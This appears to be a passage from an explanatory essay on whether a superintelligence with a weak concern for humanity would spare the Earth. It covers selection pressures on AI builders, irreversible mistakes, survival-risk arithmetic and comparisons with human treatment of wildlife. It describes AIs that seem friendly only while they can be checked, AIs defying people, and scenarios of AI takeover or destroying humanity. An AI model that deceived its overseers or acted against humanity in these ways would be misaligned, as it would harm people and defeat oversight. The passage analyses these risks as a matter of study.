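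Competing AIs could also agree to leave the Earth alone, so that none fell behind the others by sparing it. Countries have made similar agreements about fishing and mining in Antarctica, with mixed success. Superintelligences might be better at detecting cheating. But the agreement would have to cover every AI able to exploit the Earth, including any with no interest in life, and the others might have to offer those AIs resources or threaten them to get them to join.

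Selection begins before AIs compete with each other, because companies decide which ones to build. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another, so easygoing AIs would not last. Svarc argues that companies have even stronger reasons to avoid building AIs that want to destroy humanity. Both could be right, in which case companies would end up with AIs that work very hard and seem friendly for as long as anyone can check.

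### Destruction by mistake

In 1964 Donald Currey, a graduate student studying past climates, got permission to cut down a bristlecone pine in Nevada. When he counted the rings, he found that it had lived for almost 4,900 years, longer than any other tree then known. Currey destroyed the tree because he was curious about it and didn't yet know how old it was.

An AI that valued complexity could do the same thing on a larger scale. It might mistake an unusual microbe for an ordinary one, or change an ocean current to protect a reef and find out too late what else depended on the current. Its greater intelligence would help it avoid some of the mistakes people make. But it would also be doing things that nobody had tried before, and it couldn't test some of them first because there is only one Earth.

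Irreversible mistakes add up. If an AI's activities carry a risk p of destroying humanity in any one year, the chance that people survive for t years is

(1 − p)^t

With an annual risk of one in a thousand, the chance that people survive is about 37 percent after 1,000 years. With an annual risk of one in ten thousand, it is about 90 percent after 1,000 years and 37 percent after 10,000. People are safe in the long run only if the risk keeps falling. If it starts at one in a thousand and falls steadily as the AI learns, halving every century, the chance that they survive indefinitely is about 87 percent.

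An AI can lower the risk by going slowly, and a weak concern gives it little reason to do so. A billionth of the sun's output is about 20,000 times the power humanity uses, so even a slightly concerned AI could spare enough energy for an enormous amount of monitoring. But it might not be willing to postpone everything else it wanted by ten years in order to be careful.

An AI with a weak concern for humanity might also never get round to acting on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations are very bad at pursuing aims they care about only slightly, even when those aims take few resources, because deciding and arranging things takes effort. He thinks an AI might neglect humanity in this way but considers it unlikely, since an AI already planning the industry of a whole solar system could fairly easily add one more requirement.

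Levin says that when present AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious character rather than followed a calculated plan. He worries that a superintelligence could fail in the same way. He imagines one whose physics experiment overturns its picture of the world and leaves it wanting to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. A sincere concern for life would not protect humanity if the AI could suddenly lose that concern.

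### How humans have treated other species

People have protected more than the chimpanzees that Musk mentioned to Patel. By 2024 they had given some form of protection to over a sixth of the world's land and about a twelfth of the ocean. In 2025 the campaign group Survival International counted at least 196 peoples and groups who still live without contact with outsiders, and governments have closed the land where several of them live to everyone else.

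The rest of the record is much worse. The International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed about 172,000 species by October 2025 and classed more than 48,000 as threatened. Several hundred known species have died out since 1500, and many others must have died out before anyone described them. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people cleared nearly 11 million hectares of forest a year between 2015 and 2025, an area about the size of Bulgaria, though this was less than in the 1990s. Survival International thinks almost half of the uncontacted groups could disappear within ten years, mostly because of logging, mining and other intrusions.

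Chimpanzees are endangered too. There may have been a million or more in 1900, and recent estimates range from about 170,000 to 300,000. The number of western chimpanzees fell by about 80 percent between 1990 and 2014, and only about 17 percent of those left live in national parks. Hardly anybody wants chimpanzees to die out. They have declined mostly because people have killed them for meat or cleared their forests for farms and mines.

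Some chimpanzees have died because of people who were fond of them. In the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, several died after catching common human respiratory viruses, almost certainly from the researchers who studied them or from other visitors. The researchers had also kept poachers away, so the chimpanzees were probably still better off than they would have been without them. Scientists at Taï now wear masks and keep their distance, which helps protect the surviving chimpanzees from infection.

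Being useful protected horses only until cars arrived. Their numbers then fell sharply, as Soares points out, and most of those left are kept because people like having them.

Human concern for nature is weak but not negligible. People spend very roughly a thousandth of the world's economic output on protecting nature. That has not been enough, because protecting all of it would cost far more. Farms cover nearly half of the world's habitable land, and a poor family that gives up a field for chimpanzees may lose much of its income.

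The comparison therefore overstates how much a superintelligence would have to give up to spare humanity. If people could save every species for a billionth of their income, which is about $100,000 a year for the whole world, they would have done it long ago. A superintelligence that cared about humanity as much as people care about wildlife, and could live comfortably in space, could easily leave the Earth to humanity. But during a race in its first months, when it needed the Earth's land and metal as badly as the family needs its field, it might treat humanity much more as people have treated wildlife.

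The comparison with how humans treat chimpanzees is too optimistic about a superintelligence's motives. Many people are moved by a chimpanzee's face and hands, but a superintelligence might not be moved by a human's. It could also turn people into things it liked better, which nobody can yet do with chimpanzees.
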